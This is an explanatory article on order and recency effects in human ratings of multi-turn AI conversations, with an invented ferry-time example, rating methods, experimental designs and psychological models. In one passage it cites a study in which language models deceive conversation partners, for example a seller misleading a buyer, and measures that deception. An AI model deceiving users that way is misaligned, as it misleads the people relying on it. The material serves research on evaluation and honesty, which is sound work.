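# Order and recency effects in human ratings of multi-turn AI conversations

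## What do raters judge, and when does order count as a bias?

Human ratings of AI conversations show an order effect when raters score the same replies differently only because they read them in a different order. The effect is called recency when later material weighs more and primacy when earlier material does. The two can occur together, so that the beginning and end of a conversation both outweigh its middle, as Smith, Hsu and colleagues (2022) note in *Human Evaluation of Conversations is an Open Problem*, drawing on older work in psychology.

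Developers use these ratings to compare chatbots and to train them through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) describes the basic steps. Developers teach a language model to follow users' requests, collect people's preferences among its answers, and fit a second model (the reward model) to those preferences. They then tune the language model towards answers that the reward model scores highly, so a quirk of the raters can end up in the chatbot.

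A preference label records which of two responses or conversations a rater thinks is better. An honesty rating is a score for how truthful and non-misleading the model was in a transcript, which is the full written record of a conversation.

Suppose a user is planning a day on an island and a chatbot gives six replies, each counted as one turn. Turn 1 recommends a walking route. At turn 2, the user asks when the last ferry goes back, and the chatbot says eight o'clock, but the correct time is six. Turn 3 is a packing list, and turn 4 suggests a place for lunch. At turn 5, the user asks whether there is time for a swim before the boat, and the chatbot says that its earlier answer was wrong and that the last ferry leaves at six. Turn 6 is a plan for the whole day with the correct ferry time.

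A rater will struggle to give this transcript a single honesty score from 1 to 5. Five of the six replies are fine and the user ends up with the right time, but the other reply matter-of-factly makes a false claim about the one detail where an error could have left the user stranded.

Instructions for such ratings vary. In *Confidently Deceptive* (2026), a study of single replies by language models, student volunteers used a definition that counts a response as deceptive if it leaves the reader with a misleading or incorrect impression, even when each statement in it is technically true. Their instructions said not to guess at intent and reminded them that an incorrect response is not necessarily deceptive. *ASSERT* (2026), a method for auditing AI systems, also leaves intent out, on the ground that a transcript cannot reveal it. *CultureConverse* (2026) has a model judge (a language model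 standing in for the human rater) score the honesty of a whole conversation from 1 to 5, where a 2 covers a conversation with "at least one misleading/unsupported claim". Taken literally, that would limit the ferry conversation to a 2 wherever the false answer appeared.

Human honesty ratings of entire AI dialogues exist but are uncommon. In *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue From Language Models with Multi-turn RL* (Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues, 2025), language models conversed with one another in roles such as a seller persuading a buyer to visit a house. Twenty annotators scored 60 of the dialogues for deceptiveness from 1 to 5.

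### How developers collect labels on long conversations

The simplest method is to ask raters only about the final reply, which Lambert describes as the normal practice. Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) used this method to build *HelpSteer3-Preference*, a public collection of 40,476 comparisons of replies from 17 language models. Annotators read the earlier conversation, which averaged 3.5 turns, and then rated their preference between two versions of the last reply on a six-step scale. *Regressing the Relative Future* (2024) describes a similar approach to training, in which the simplest way to turn a dialogue into a single-turn task is to train on its last turn and treat the rest as context.

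For the ferry transcript, this method would show the rater turns 1 to 5 and two candidate versions of turn 6. Both candidates follow the same history, including the false answer in turn 2, so that answer gives the rater no direct reason to prefer either. The label depends almost entirely on the last turn because the rater was asked about that turn. This is a recency bias only if someone later treats the label as a judgment of the whole conversation.

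Other projects have raters choose between replies at every turn. For *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022), crowdworkers chatted with language models, mostly of 52 billion parameters. At each model turn, the worker saw two possible replies, picked the "more helpful and honest" one, and continued the conversation from there. A typical conversation produced about four comparisons. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (Meta, 2024) describes a similar choice between two replies to each user prompt, with an editing step in which annotators improve the reply they preferred.

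When the conversation continues from the reply the rater chose, the rater's early choices affect every later turn. If the rater at turn 2 had seen one reply with eight o'clock and another with six, and had picked the second, there would have been no correction at turn 5 to judge. Such transcripts are awkward for studying order because the rater's choices partly determine what they contain.

The remaining method is to judge the whole transcript, either by scoring it or by choosing between two complete conversations. *ACUTE-EVAL* (2019) developed the second format for chatbots that make small talk. Smith and colleagues compared several of these procedures on open-domain chatbots, in conversations where person and bot each spoke six times. In one version, crowdworkers marked every reply as it arrived and then scored the bot from 1 to 5 at the end. In another, evaluators read two finished conversations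 and said which speaker they would prefer to talk to for a long time. Judging whole conversations can reveal faults that only show up across turns, such as repetition and self-contradiction. However, Smith and colleagues also note that relying on a single evaluation at the end may miss changes in the model's performance along the way. For conversations that mix text and images, *InterMT* (2025) reports human preference labels on both individual turns and the whole conversation.

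A bias towards the last turn is most likely to distort ratings of whole conversations, because the rater has to combine six replies into one number and nobody sees how they do it.

Raters judging honesty may not know what is false. Bai and colleagues told their crowdworkers that "lying isn't helpful" but did not expect them to do much fact-checking, and the workers often preferred replies containing web links that did not work. Wang and colleagues, by contrast, encouraged annotators to search the internet. A rater who never looks up the ferry timetable learns that turn 2 was false only because turn 5 admits it. Such a rater might give a better honesty score to a model that repeated the wrong time to the end. That would be a serious rating failure, but it would come from the rater's lack of knowledge rather than from the order of the turns. An experiment on order has to make sure that raters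 know the facts, or it may mistake this lack of knowledge for an order effect.

### Turns, candidates and the work queue

"Order" can mean at least three things in a rating job, and people often cite studies of one as if they were about another.

The ferry example concerns the order of turns within a transcript. A rater shows a recency effect here if they give the plan at turn 6 more weight than the packing list at turn 3 merely because the plan came later.

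Raters comparing two replies may also show position bias, favouring the reply on the left, or the one they read second, whatever the replies contain. Smith and colleagues randomized the order of the two replies when they asked for a choice at every turn. Wang and colleagues checked their finished data for a preference for either position. On a scale from −3 (first response much better) to 3 (second response much better), the mean was −0.003, with a standard deviation of 1.95, which suggests little overall position bias. This result does not show whether the annotators gave too much weight to late turns, since both candidates sat at the same point in the conversation.

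Finally, a rater works through a queue of items, and one item can affect how they score the next. *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (2025) describes an example from a project in which people scored texts for subjectivity. After several highly subjective texts in a row, one annotator felt more sensitive to objectivity and tended to score the following texts lower than they might have otherwise. This is one person's report, and the texts were not AI conversations. But a rater who has just read five transcripts full of invented facts could easily judge the ferry conversation more leniently for the same reason.

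A single task can involve all of these. Someone who reads two whole conversations in sequence before picking a winner will have just read the second one's last turn. If the second conversation wins too often, the win counts alone can't show whether raters favor whichever conversation comes second, respond to a strong closing reply, or both.

### The exchange test

Order counts as a bias if swapping two independent turns changes the rating, when each reply moves with the question it answers and nothing else changes.

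In the ferry transcript, turns 3 and 4 qualify because the packing list and the lunch suggestion don't depend on each other. If raters who see the packing list first give systematically different scores from raters who see the lunch suggestion first, the difference comes from order, because the content is identical. The test compares average scores because individual ratings vary by chance, so one rater's change of mind would prove little.

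A simple example shows how order could bias a rating. Suppose a conversation has six unrelated questions, and five replies deserve a 5 and one deserves a 1. A rater who weighs all turns equally gives about 4.3 wherever the bad reply falls. If the last turn instead carries half the weight and the other five share the rest equally, the score is 4.6 when the bad reply is at turn 2 and 3.0 when it is at turn 6. Real raters probably do not compute weighted averages, but the example gives a sense of how large the effect could be.

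*Evidence Order Bias*, an essay on the blog Overcoming Bias, states the old principle behind the test, that a person who learns A and then B should end up with the same beliefs as one who learns B and then A. This follows from probability theory, because each independent piece of evidence multiplies the odds of a hypothesis by some factor, and the product is the same in any order.

Horne and Livengood (2017), in *Ordering effects, updating effects, and the specter of global skepticism*, examined arguments for distrusting people's intuitions about thought experiments because those intuitions shift with the order of presentation. They argue that the norm "order should not matter" is ambiguous. On one reading, people clearly violate the norm, but it is false; on another, there is only weak evidence that they violate it. For ratings of conversations, it helps to distinguish a score given midway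 from one given after reading everything. A midway score for turn 4 may reasonably depend on what the rater learned from turns 1 to 3. The exchange test applies to the final score, because by then both groups of raters have read the same six turns.

The condition "change nothing else" is also harder to satisfy than it sounds. Sher, McKenzie and colleagues (2022) point out that norms of this type assume the information stays constant across contexts, when a context often carries subtle cues that people can sensibly respond to. Order can be such a cue. A model that gives one vague answer and then five precise ones may seem to have adapted to its user. If the vague answer comes last instead, the model may seem to have lost track of the conversation. A rater who draws these conclusions from unrelated turns is reading too much into the sequence, but the turns in ordinary conversations are seldom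 unrelated.

Turns 2 and 5 of the ferry transcript fail the independence condition. If they are swapped, the model takes back a claim before making it. The rating should then change, because the false time comes after the true one and the model never openly withdraws it. The exchange test therefore can't directly show whether raters give a correction too much credit, but it can show whether a false answer lowers the honesty rating more at turn 6 than at turn 2 in a conversation of unrelated questions where the model never corrects it. No published experiment appears to have collected human honesty ratings while varying the position of a falsehood in an AI transcript this way. Most of the relevant evidence comes from ratings of quality, from psychology, and from model judges.

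### When the end deserves more weight

Sometimes a rater is right to care most about how a conversation ended. In *Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning from Preference Human Feedback*, Shani, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) argue for comparing complete conversations because only the full conversation shows whether the model reached its objective. They give the example of a chatbot that lacks the information to answer well and asks the user for details. On its own, the question may look like a failure to answer. Whether it was a good move depends on the user's reply and how the chatbot used it.

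If a rater is judging whether the user got a workable plan for the day, turn 6 of the ferry transcript contains most of the answer, so a rater who weights it heavily is attending to the relevant evidence. The same is true of the final turn in a debugging session that ends with working code after four failed attempts. In both cases the rater is weighting the outcome, which happens to come late. If the model had produced the finished plan at turn 3 and spent the remaining turns on small talk, a sensible rater would put the weight on turn 3.

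The defence is much weaker when raters are judging whether the model said something false. That was settled at turn 2, and a pleasant, accurate reply at turn 6 is no evidence that the earlier one was accurate. *ASSERT* holds that even an explicit correction shows repair but does not by itself undo the earlier misrepresentation. A rater who gives the ferry conversation full marks for honesty because it ended well is judging its usefulness instead.

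Part of the defence still holds, because honesty can also be judged by its effect on the listener's beliefs. Abdulhai and colleagues measured deception in several ways and compared each measure with the human ratings of their dialogues. One measure was the share of the speaker's utterances that contained false information. Another, which they call belief misalignment, is the change in the distance between the listener's beliefs and the truth from the start of the conversation to the end, divided by the number of utterances. On the ferry question, the share of false utterances is one in six, whether or not the error is later corrected. Belief misalignment is zero or negative if the user accepts the correction, because the user ends up no further from the truth than at the start.

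The correlation with human ratings was 0.79 for belief misalignment and 0.61 for the share of false utterances. Belief misalignment also captures omissions and misleading half-truths, which a count of false statements misses, and that alone could explain the gap. The study covered only 60 dialogues and was not designed to vary where the falsehoods appeared or whether the speaker withdrew them, so these correlations are not enough to conclude that people grade honesty by the listener's final beliefs.

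## How can an order effect be measured?

Researchers can look for an order effect in existing ratings by checking whether scores for late turns predict the overall rating of the conversation better than scores for early turns do. To show that order caused a difference, they need an experiment that changes only the order. They can move the same falsehood earlier or later in the transcript, or swap the positions of two candidates to test for position bias.

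### Regression on the turn scores

Suppose raters score each of a chatbot's six replies and then give the whole conversation one score. An analyst can fit this equation:

overall score = b0 + b1·x1 + b2·x2 + b3·x3 + b4·x4 + b5·x5 + b6·x6 + error

Here x1 is the score for turn 1, x2 the score for turn 2, and so on. The usual fitting method, ordinary least squares, finds the values of b that minimize the total squared error across all the conversations. Each coefficient from b1 to b6 is the expected rise in the overall score when that turn scores one point higher and the other five stay the same. If raters weighed every turn equally, all six would be about 0.17. For the earlier example of a rater who gives the last turn half the weight, b6 would be 0.5 and the other five would be 0.1 each.

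Smith and colleagues ran a regression of this kind on their chatbot ratings and found generally larger coefficients for later turns, which they call a possible recency bias. Several other things can also make the last coefficient large, so the pattern may not be a recency bias.

Quality can change over a conversation. Lu, Jeuring and Gatt (2025), in *Evaluating LLM-Generated Versus Human-Authored Responses in Role-Play Dialogues*, asked 38 people to rate replies in a simulated negotiation, some written by a language model and others by humans. Over 23 turns, ratings of the model's replies fell while ratings of the human-written replies rose slightly. On a five-point scale of overall quality, the difference shifted in favour of the human writers by 0.029 points per turn, or about 0.6 points from the first turn to the last. Participants rated both kinds of reply at the same points in the dialogue,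 so tiredness alone is unlikely to explain the change.

This kind of drift can inflate b6. Some conversations go wrong at turn 4 and stay wrong, while others stay good to the end. The score for turn 6 then partly measures how much of the conversation went badly, including faults such as repetition that the earlier scores don't capture. A rater who weighed every fault equally could still appear to give the last turn extra weight.

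The opening turns have the opposite problem because, as Smith and colleagues point out, they are often greetings, which may be hard to judge. If raters mark "Hi, how are you?" more or less at random, b1 shrinks towards zero, even if the opening matters to them.

The last reply may also show whether the chatbot did its job, as the day plan does in the ferry conversation. If people are rating usefulness, a large b6 could then mean that they reasonably care about the outcome.

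Finally, the same person usually scores both the individual turns and the whole conversation. A rater in a good mood at turn 6 is probably still in one a few seconds later, when they score the whole conversation. Smith and colleagues collected both scores on one screen and acknowledge that this may have made the scores correlate.

Ghazarian, Hedayatnia and colleagues (2021), in *User Response and Sentiment Prediction for Automatic Dialogue Evaluation*, show how much the choice of rater can matter. In-house annotators marked whether each reply in a set of spoken chatbot conversations had a problem, and rated each conversation from 1 to 5. The average of their marks tracked their own overall ratings reasonably well, but not the ratings left by the users who had held the conversations. Ghazarian and colleagues suggest that this is because annotators could reread the dialogue, while users may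 have forgotten parts of it. The annotators may also have kept their two sets of scores consistent with each other. Having one group score the turns and another score the whole conversation would remove that link, but would not address drift or task success.

The regression is still worth running where both kinds of score exist, because it takes almost no effort. The analyst should report an interval for the difference between b6 and the other coefficients, since scores for neighbouring turns tend to rise and fall together, which makes each coefficient imprecise.

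### Moving the falsehood

An experimenter can apply the exchange test to a falsehood by preparing two versions of a conversation made of unrelated questions. In one version, the ferry question and its false answer come at turn 2. In the other, they swap places with the exchange at turn 6. The experimenter should randomly assign each rater only one version, because anyone who read both would notice the change. Random assignment spreads strict and lenient raters roughly evenly between the two groups, so the difference between the groups' average honesty scores estimates the effect of position.

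A single pair of transcripts would show the effect of order for only one falsehood in one conversation. People may forgive a wrong ferry time more easily after reading good travel advice, while order might affect their ratings of a wrong drug dose differently. The experiment therefore needs many falsehoods and many conversations, with each falsehood appearing in both positions.

Raters also have to recognise the falsehood. Nourani, King and Ragan (2020), in *The Role of Domain Expertise in User Trust*, had 116 people review 40 photographs of insects and other arthropods with labels from a simulated AI classifier. Twenty-one of the labels were wrong. Some participants saw all the correct labels first, and others all the wrong ones. Among people who had studied entomology for at least a year, those who saw the errors first trusted the system less. The order made no clear difference to novices,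 who often lacked the knowledge to spot the errors. An experiment using the ferry conversation could find no order effect for the same reason if raters don't have the timetable.

Nourani and colleagues asked for a trust rating after every five images and compared the averages. Early on, one group had seen only errors and the other only correct labels, so part of the difference in their trust was justified. Freel, Pias and colleagues (2025), in *How Misclassification Severity and Timing Influence User Trust in AI Image Classification*, asked for trust after participants had seen all the images. Each of the 364 participants viewed 14 images and was randomly assigned to see the classifier's single error first, last, somewhere in between, or not at all. This design is closer to what a study of conversations needs. Both experiments concern image classifiers, so they are useful precedents for the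 design but don't settle how people rate dialogue.

The best templates for constructing the conversations come from studies of model judges. In *LALM-as-a-Judge*, Ivry and Watanabe (2026) started with 100 harmless spoken dialogues of 3 to 10 turns and replaced one turn at a time with an unsafe one, leaving the rest unchanged. They used eight kinds of unsafe content, including deception, at five levels of severity, which produced 24,000 variants. Language models that process audio or text then scored each dialogue for safety. Ivry and Watanabe measured position bias as the drop in score from the harmless original when the last turn was unsafe, minus the drop when the first turn was unsafe.

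The same calculation works for human honesty ratings:

position effect = (clean score − score with the falsehood last) − (clean score − score with the falsehood first)

A positive result means that a late falsehood lowers the score more than an early one. The clean version is worth including, even though its score cancels out and omitting it would save money, because it shows whether raters noticed the falsehood at all. If the score is the same with and without the falsehood, finding no difference between the positions is very weak evidence that position doesn't matter.

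To check their material, Ivry and Watanabe also had five human raters judge each of 160 dialogues without knowing where any unsafe turn was. On average, the raters recognised 97% of the unsafe dialogues and wrongly flagged 15% of the safe ones. This showed that people could hear the problem, and a study of falsehoods would need a similar check. It did not test whether people judged a late unsafe turn more harshly than an early one.

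A language model wrote a new unsafe turn for each position to fit the surrounding conversation, so the wording changed along with the position. Averaging over many dialogues helps, but the design would need to move the same self-contained question and answer between positions to avoid the problem.

*AMEL* (Temkit, 2026) tested whether a model judge's earlier yes-or-no verdicts affect its next one, so it concerns the order of items in a work queue. Temkit put five turns biased towards "no" at the start of a 50-turn history, at the end, or spread through it, and filled the other 45 turns with an even mix of verdicts. A study of honesty ratings could place five small falsehoods in a long transcript in the same way. Comparing the start and end versions would test for primacy and recency, and the spread-out version would show whether a run of falsehoods lowers ratings more than the same number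 spread out.

These two studies analysed verdicts from language models for order effects, so the results do not describe people. Temkit ran no parallel study with human judges and lists this as a limitation.

### Swapping the candidates

When raters compare two replies, the experimenter can show reply A first to half of them and reply B first to the other half. This is called counterbalancing. Each reply then appears in each position equally often, so a difference in quality cannot favour either position overall. Without position bias, the reply shown second should win half the time.

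In an invented example, reply A is better than reply B and wins 70% of comparisons when it comes second but only 60% when it comes first. The second reply therefore wins 70% of comparisons when it is A and 40% when it is B. If each order is used in half the comparisons, the second reply wins 55% overall and the first wins 45%, a gap of ten points, even though most raters preferred A in both orders.

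Another method is to show the same rater both orders, with some time in between, and count how often their preference reverses. Someone who picks the reply shown second both times has changed their preference with the order. But people who find the two replies about equally good will often change their minds by chance, so the total number of reversals exaggerates the bias. Comparing the number of reversals in each direction is more useful. If 30 raters choose the reply shown second both times and 10 choose the one shown first both times, there is probably a bias towards the second position. Twenty of each would mean no overall bias, although some individuals might still consistently prefer one position.

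Researchers often randomise the order of the candidate replies, as Lu and colleagues did at each turn. Randomising stops position bias from helping one system more than another. To measure the bias, researchers also have to record each reply's position and compare win rates across positions.

An experimenter who wants to separate position bias from recency when raters compare two complete conversations has to vary both the order of the conversations and the order of the turns within them. Half of the raters would read conversation A second, and within each half, some would get a version of A with its strongest reply last and others a version with that reply early. Position bias would make whichever conversation raters read second win more often, while recency within the transcript would make A win more often when its strongest reply came last, whether raters read A first or second.

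### Why corrections are harder to test

A correction comes after the false statement it corrects, so raters who see a correction have read something true about the ferry more recently than something false. If they rate that conversation as more honest, they may value the model's admission, or they may just be giving more weight to what they read last.

Moving the correction doesn't fully solve this. Let f be the turn with the falsehood, g the number of turns from there to the correction, and t the number of turns after the correction. The length of the conversation is

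N = f + g + t

For the ferry conversation this is 6 = 2 + 3 + 1. If N stays at 6, changing one of the other three numbers requires changing at least one more. If the model corrects itself at turn 3 instead of turn 5, the correction is further from the end (t goes from 1 to 3), but the user also spends less time with the wrong information (g goes from 3 to 1). Raters who score the late correction lower could be responding fairly to the longer delay.

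Research on robots shows why the timing of an attempt to repair trust should be tested separately. Nayyar and Wagner (2018) describe an experiment in which a robot made a mistake and later offered to lead people to an exit in a simulated emergency. When the robot apologised or made a promise just after the mistake, 40% of participants followed it. When it delivered the same message during the emergency, 79% did. Nayyar and Wagner say it was unclear why timing had such a large effect. Other messages, such as greetings, did not restore trust, so hearing the robot say something was not enough.

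An experimenter can test whether recency explains a correction's effect on the honesty score by adding neutral turns after the correction. If the correction still raises the score after the rater has read six more ordinary replies, recency probably doesn't explain the whole increase. If most of the increase disappears, recency probably accounted for much of it.

These extra turns have to be neutral in practice. In Temkit's main experiment, even a history with equal numbers of "yes" and "no" verdicts pushed model judges towards "no". Replacing that history with factual questions, such as the capital of France, reduced the shift by a factor of about four in one model and 2.5 in another. Human raters may react differently, but it would be sensible to have a separate group score the neutral turns on their own first.

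Adding turns also makes the transcript longer, and one false answer out of twelve may seem less serious than one out of six. It is better to keep the length fixed and move neutral turns from before the correction to after it. With ten turns, five versions are enough to look at the main possibilities:

| Version | Falsehood | Correction | Turns after correction | Average honesty score (invented) |
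|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early falsehood, no correction | Turn 2 | None | – | 2.8 |
| Late falsehood, no correction | Turn 7 | None | – | 2.6 |
| Early falsehood, early correction | Turn 2 | Turn 4 | 6 | 3.3 |
| Early falsehood, late correction | Turn 2 | Turn 9 | 1 | 3.6 |
| Late falsehood, late correction | Turn 7 | Turn 9 | 1 | 3.4 |

In the corrected versions, the user asks whether there is anything else to know about the harbour, and the chatbot says that it gave the wrong time for the last ferry. In the uncorrected versions, the chatbot answers the same question by saying that the ticket office takes cards. All raters get the correct timetable before they start.

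### Reading the invented results

The ordinary test for recency compares an early falsehood with a late one when neither is corrected. The late one lowers the score by 0.2 points more.

When the falsehood is at turn 2, correcting it at turn 4 raises the score from 2.8 to 3.3. Six neutral turns follow the correction, so recency probably explains little of this increase. Moving the correction to turn 9 raises the score by another 0.3. The chatbot has then left the user with the wrong time for seven turns instead of two, which doesn't make it more honest, so recency is the more likely explanation for the extra 0.3. If the two scores had been equal, the result would be harder to interpret, because a recency effect and a penalty for the delay could have cancelled each other out.

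An experimenter who compared only the uncorrected early falsehood with the late correction would have found an increase of 0.8 and might have attributed all of it to the value of admitting the error.

Moving the falsehood and the correction together can also be misleading, because their order effects can nearly cancel out. With two turns between them in both cases, the early pair scores 3.3 and the late pair 3.4. The difference is only 0.1 because moving the falsehood later lowers the score by 0.2, while moving the correction later raises it by 0.3.

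Another version of the ferry experiment could test whether it matters who provides the correction. *Correct Yourself, Keep My Trust* (2026) compared a chatbot that corrected itself with corrections from a webpage or an expert, and participants interpreted self-correction as a sign of honesty. In the ferry experiment, the user could say at turn 9 that they had checked the timetable and the last boat leaves at six. The rater would then read the correct time equally late in the conversation, but the chatbot would not have admitted its mistake. If this version scored as well as the one in which the chatbot corrects itself, raters would seem to be responding to the true information rather than to the admission.

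### How many raters?

If individual honesty scores in this experiment have a standard deviation of 1 point, the 0.2-point difference between the early and late falsehoods is also a standardised difference of 0.2. (A standardised difference, d, is the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation.) The number of raters needed in each group is roughly

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d²

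The 1.96 sets a 5% chance of finding an effect when there is none. The 0.84 sets the power at 80%, so the experiment would detect a real difference of this size four times out of five. Detecting d = 0.2 takes about 393 raters per group, or nearly 2,000 for all five versions. Detecting the 0.3-point effect of moving the correction would take only about 175 per group.

An experimenter needs more raters to test whether a correction at turn 9 raises ratings more after a late falsehood than after an early one, because the test compares two differences, each with its own sampling error. Detecting a 0.2-point gap between those differences would take about 785 raters in each of four groups. Freel and colleagues had 364 participants across 16 conditions, or about 23 per condition. Pooling the conditions by when the error occurred gives about 91 people for each timing. A sample of that size is enough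 to detect a standardised difference of about 0.4 but would often miss one of 0.2.

Measuring an order effect by swapping the positions of two candidate replies can take thousands of comparisons. If the second reply wins 52.5% of comparisons and the first wins 47.5%, the gap between positions is five points, and detecting it takes a little over 3,000 comparisons. Detecting a ten-point gap with the same risk of error takes only about 780.

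All these figures assume that each judgment is independent. In practice, the same person may make dozens of comparisons, and hundreds of people may score the same few transcripts. Temkit's experiment produced 8,387 measurements from 63 test items, but because measurements of the same item tended to resemble each other, Temkit estimated that they were worth about 870 independent ones. The problem is smaller when every conversation appears in all five versions, because a transcript that raters generally like will raise all five averages. But the effect of position may still differ between falsehoods, so having 393 raters per group read the same ferry conversation would measure the effect precisely for that conversation while providing only weak evidence about conversations in general. Ivry and Watanabe dealt with this by treating the dialogue as the unit when they calculated their margins of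 error. They repeatedly drew 100 dialogues at random from their original 100, allowing repeats and keeping all the variants of each dialogue together, and looked at how much the results changed.

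## Why would the last turn weigh more, and when does the first?

People who have just read a transcript usually remember its last reply better than its early ones, so if they rate it from memory, the last reply will affect the rating more. This is the simplest explanation for a recency effect, and it implies that the effect should shrink if the rater waits before scoring.

Miller and Campbell tested the role of timing in 1959 with material from a civil trial. They presented each side's case as one block and varied the delays between the blocks and before people gave an opinion. The second side had the advantage when the blocks were a week apart and people gave their opinion right after the second. When people took in the blocks one right after the other and gave their opinion a week later, the first side had the advantage. Memories fade quickly at first and then more slowly, so the second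 block's advantage is large on the day and small a week later. But forgetting doesn't explain why the first side then had the advantage, so something else must favour early material.

*Human–AI collaboration* reports a similar reversal over a much shorter delay. People who chose between two AI agents straight away tended to pick the one they had encountered last, while people who filled in a questionnaire before choosing tended to pick the first. The delay may not be the only cause, since the questionnaire also made people think about the agents.

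Raters normally score a conversation as soon as they finish reading it, when the last turn has its greatest advantage. But the transcript is usually still on the screen, so raters who think to scroll back can reread an early turn before scoring instead of relying on memory.

### First impressions

The classic evidence for primacy comes from Asch (1946), who gave people a list of adjectives describing a person: intelligent, industrious, impulsive, critical, stubborn, envious. Others got the same list in reverse. The group that got "intelligent" first formed the better impression. As the Bonn Institute explains, Asch thought people actively organise what they learn into a meaningful whole. On this view, the early words change what the later ones mean, so "critical" suggests good judgment in someone already described as intelligent, but spite in someone already described as envious.

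Anderson (1965) moved a block of unfavourable adjectives through a list of favourable ones, much as an experimenter might move a falsehood through a transcript. The later the block came, the less it lowered the rating. Anderson attributed this to people paying less attention as a list goes on.

The two explanations predict different results when people have to attend to every word. *Number averaging behavior* (1970) reports that, in research up to then, primacy appeared mainly when people gave one judgment at the end. When they had to pronounce the words, recall them or give a judgment after each one, the order effect disappeared or turned into recency. Saying "envious" aloud keeps attention on the word without obviously changing its meaning, so the result favours Anderson's explanation.

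There is direct evidence that early impressions change how people read later information. *Information distortion in the evaluation of a single option* (Bond, Carlson and colleagues, 2007) reports three experiments in which people evaluated one option, such as a product they might buy. People who started with a favourable view rated the option's later attributes more favourably, and those who started with an unfavourable view rated them less favourably. The paper also describes an earlier experiment in which the order of the information made one of two brands the early favourite, and about 70% of participants went on to choose that brand.

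A very good first reply could lead a rater to interpret a vague claim at turn 4 more charitably. It should help less with a plain falsehood. A rater who has the ferry timetable can't easily excuse a wrong departure time of "eight o'clock", however helpful the earlier walking route was. First impressions may therefore matter more for ratings of quality, or for half-truths, than for false statements that the rater can check.

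Raters also know in advance that they will give a score. Bond and colleagues cite a review by Hastie and Park (1986), which argued that people who form a judgment as information arrives tend towards primacy, while those who form one later from memory tend towards recency. Raters with clear instructions probably do some of both, judging partly as they read and partly from memory.

### Peaks and endings

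The peak-end rule is a separate explanation of why endings matter. It holds that people's overall memory of an experience is close to the average of its most intense and last moments, and depends little on how long the experience lasted. Kahneman, Fredrickson and colleagues (1993) had people keep a hand in painfully cold water for 60 seconds and, in another trial, for the same 60 seconds plus 30 more in which the water warmed slightly. Given a choice of which trial to repeat, most people chose the longer one, although it included all the pain of the shorter one and more.

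In the earlier example of five replies worth a 5 and one worth a 1, a rater who followed the peak-end rule would give the conversation a 3 if the bad reply (the "peak") came at turn 2, and a 1 if it came last. Adding six more good replies after an early bad one would raise the average score from 4.3 to about 4.7 but leave the peak-end score at 3.

So the rule predicts that the ending gets extra weight and that later good turns do little to offset a bad early one. It is doubtful that the rule applies to raters, because they read about a ferry that somebody else might miss, while a person with a hand in cold water feels the pain directly. The rule better fits users who rate a conversation they have just had, especially a frustrating one.

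### The belief-adjustment model

Hogarth and Einhorn's *Order effects in belief updating* (1992) tried to predict when people would show recency and when primacy. In their belief-adjustment model, a person holds a current belief and adjusts it as evidence arrives. *A Pragmatic Account of the Weak Evidence Effect* gives the general form:

new belief = old belief + weight × (strength of evidence − reference point)

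The reference point depends on the task. In an estimation task, each item suggests a level, and people compare it with their current belief. A rater might think that turn 3 deserves a 4 and move their running average towards 4. If they move 1/k of the way at turn k, every turn gets equal weight. If they always move half the way, the last turn gets half the weight, the one before it a quarter, and so on.

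In an evaluation task, each item counts for or against a hypothesis, and the reference point is zero. Let S be the belief, from 0 to 1, that the chatbot is honest, and let s be the strength of the new evidence, from −1 to +1. The rules are:

after negative evidence: new S = S + α × S × s

after positive evidence: new S = S + β × (1 − S) × s

The constants α and β measure how sensitive the person is to negative and positive evidence. With both set to 1, and one good and one bad item of equal strength (+0.5 and −0.5), a rater who starts at 0.5 ends up in different places:

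| Order | Start | After first item | After second item |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good, then bad | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.375 |
| Bad, then good | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.625 |

The weights S and (1 − S) cause the difference. Bad news removes a share of the current belief, S, so it lowers belief more after good news has raised it. Good news closes a share of the remaining gap to 1, which is 1 − S, so it raises belief more after bad news has widened that gap. Each item therefore has the most effect when it contradicts what came before, and no later item can counter the last one. Ibrahim and Shehata (1993), in *Information Sequence, Response Mode and Asset Valuation Judgment*, call this a contrast or surprise effect. Adelman, Bresnick and colleagues, in *Information Order Effects on Expert Judgment*, likewise describe the prediction that the same disconfirming information has more impact on a stronger belief.

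Under the odds rule described earlier, the good item triples the odds and the bad item divides them by three, so the belief returns to 0.5 in either order. In the belief-adjustment model, people overshoot on the second item.

If the good item has strength a and the bad item has strength −b, the two orders produce final beliefs that differ by α × β × a × b, whatever the starting belief. In the example, the difference is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. When all the evidence points the same way, order makes no difference. Two bad items of strength −0.5 and −0.2, for instance, multiply S by 0.5 and 0.8, and the result is the same in either order.

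The effect can be large in a longer conversation. For example, a chatbot might answer six unrelated questions with five good replies worth +0.2 each and one falsehood worth −0.5. The final belief in the chatbot's honesty is 0.71 if the falsehood comes at turn 2, and 0.42 if it comes at turn 6.

In this model, recency in honesty ratings depends on raters treating good replies as evidence of honesty. If they give an accurate packing list a strength of zero because a chatbot ought to produce one, only the falsehood changes their belief, and the model predicts the same score wherever the falsehood appears. By this reasoning, recency should be weaker in honesty ratings than in quality ratings, where every good reply counts in the chatbot's favour.

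### Length, complexity and when people answer

The formulas above describe someone who updates after every item. Hogarth and Einhorn argued that people do this when somebody asks them for a judgment at each step, but not always when they give a single judgment at the end. Their predictions for mixed evidence are roughly these:

| Evidence | Judgment after each item | One judgment at the end |
|---|---|---|
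| Short series, simple items | Recency | Primacy |
| Short series, complex items | Recency | Recency |
| Long series | Pull towards primacy | Pull towards primacy |

A short series has about a dozen items or fewer. If the items are simple, a person judging at the end can start from the first one and adjust once for all the others together, usually by too little, so the first item weighs more. If the items are complex, holding them all in mind is too much work, so the person updates along the way without being asked, and the recency effect returns. In a long series, people tire and their opinions settle, so each further item moves them less.

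Asking for a judgment at every step could increase recency instead of reducing it. In *How Children Form and Update Beliefs from an Evidence Series* (Schlottmann, 2018), 80 children aged six and nine judged either after each piece of information or once at the end. Children who updated continuously showed strong but short-lived recency, and they also developed more stable beliefs that reflected everything they had heard. If adults behave similarly, recency would be strongest in a final score collected seconds after the last update.

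The implication applies most clearly when raters keep revising one verdict on the whole conversation, such as how honest the chatbot seems so far. Rating a single turn, such as how good turn 4 was, is a different task, and these experiments don't show whether it has the same effect.

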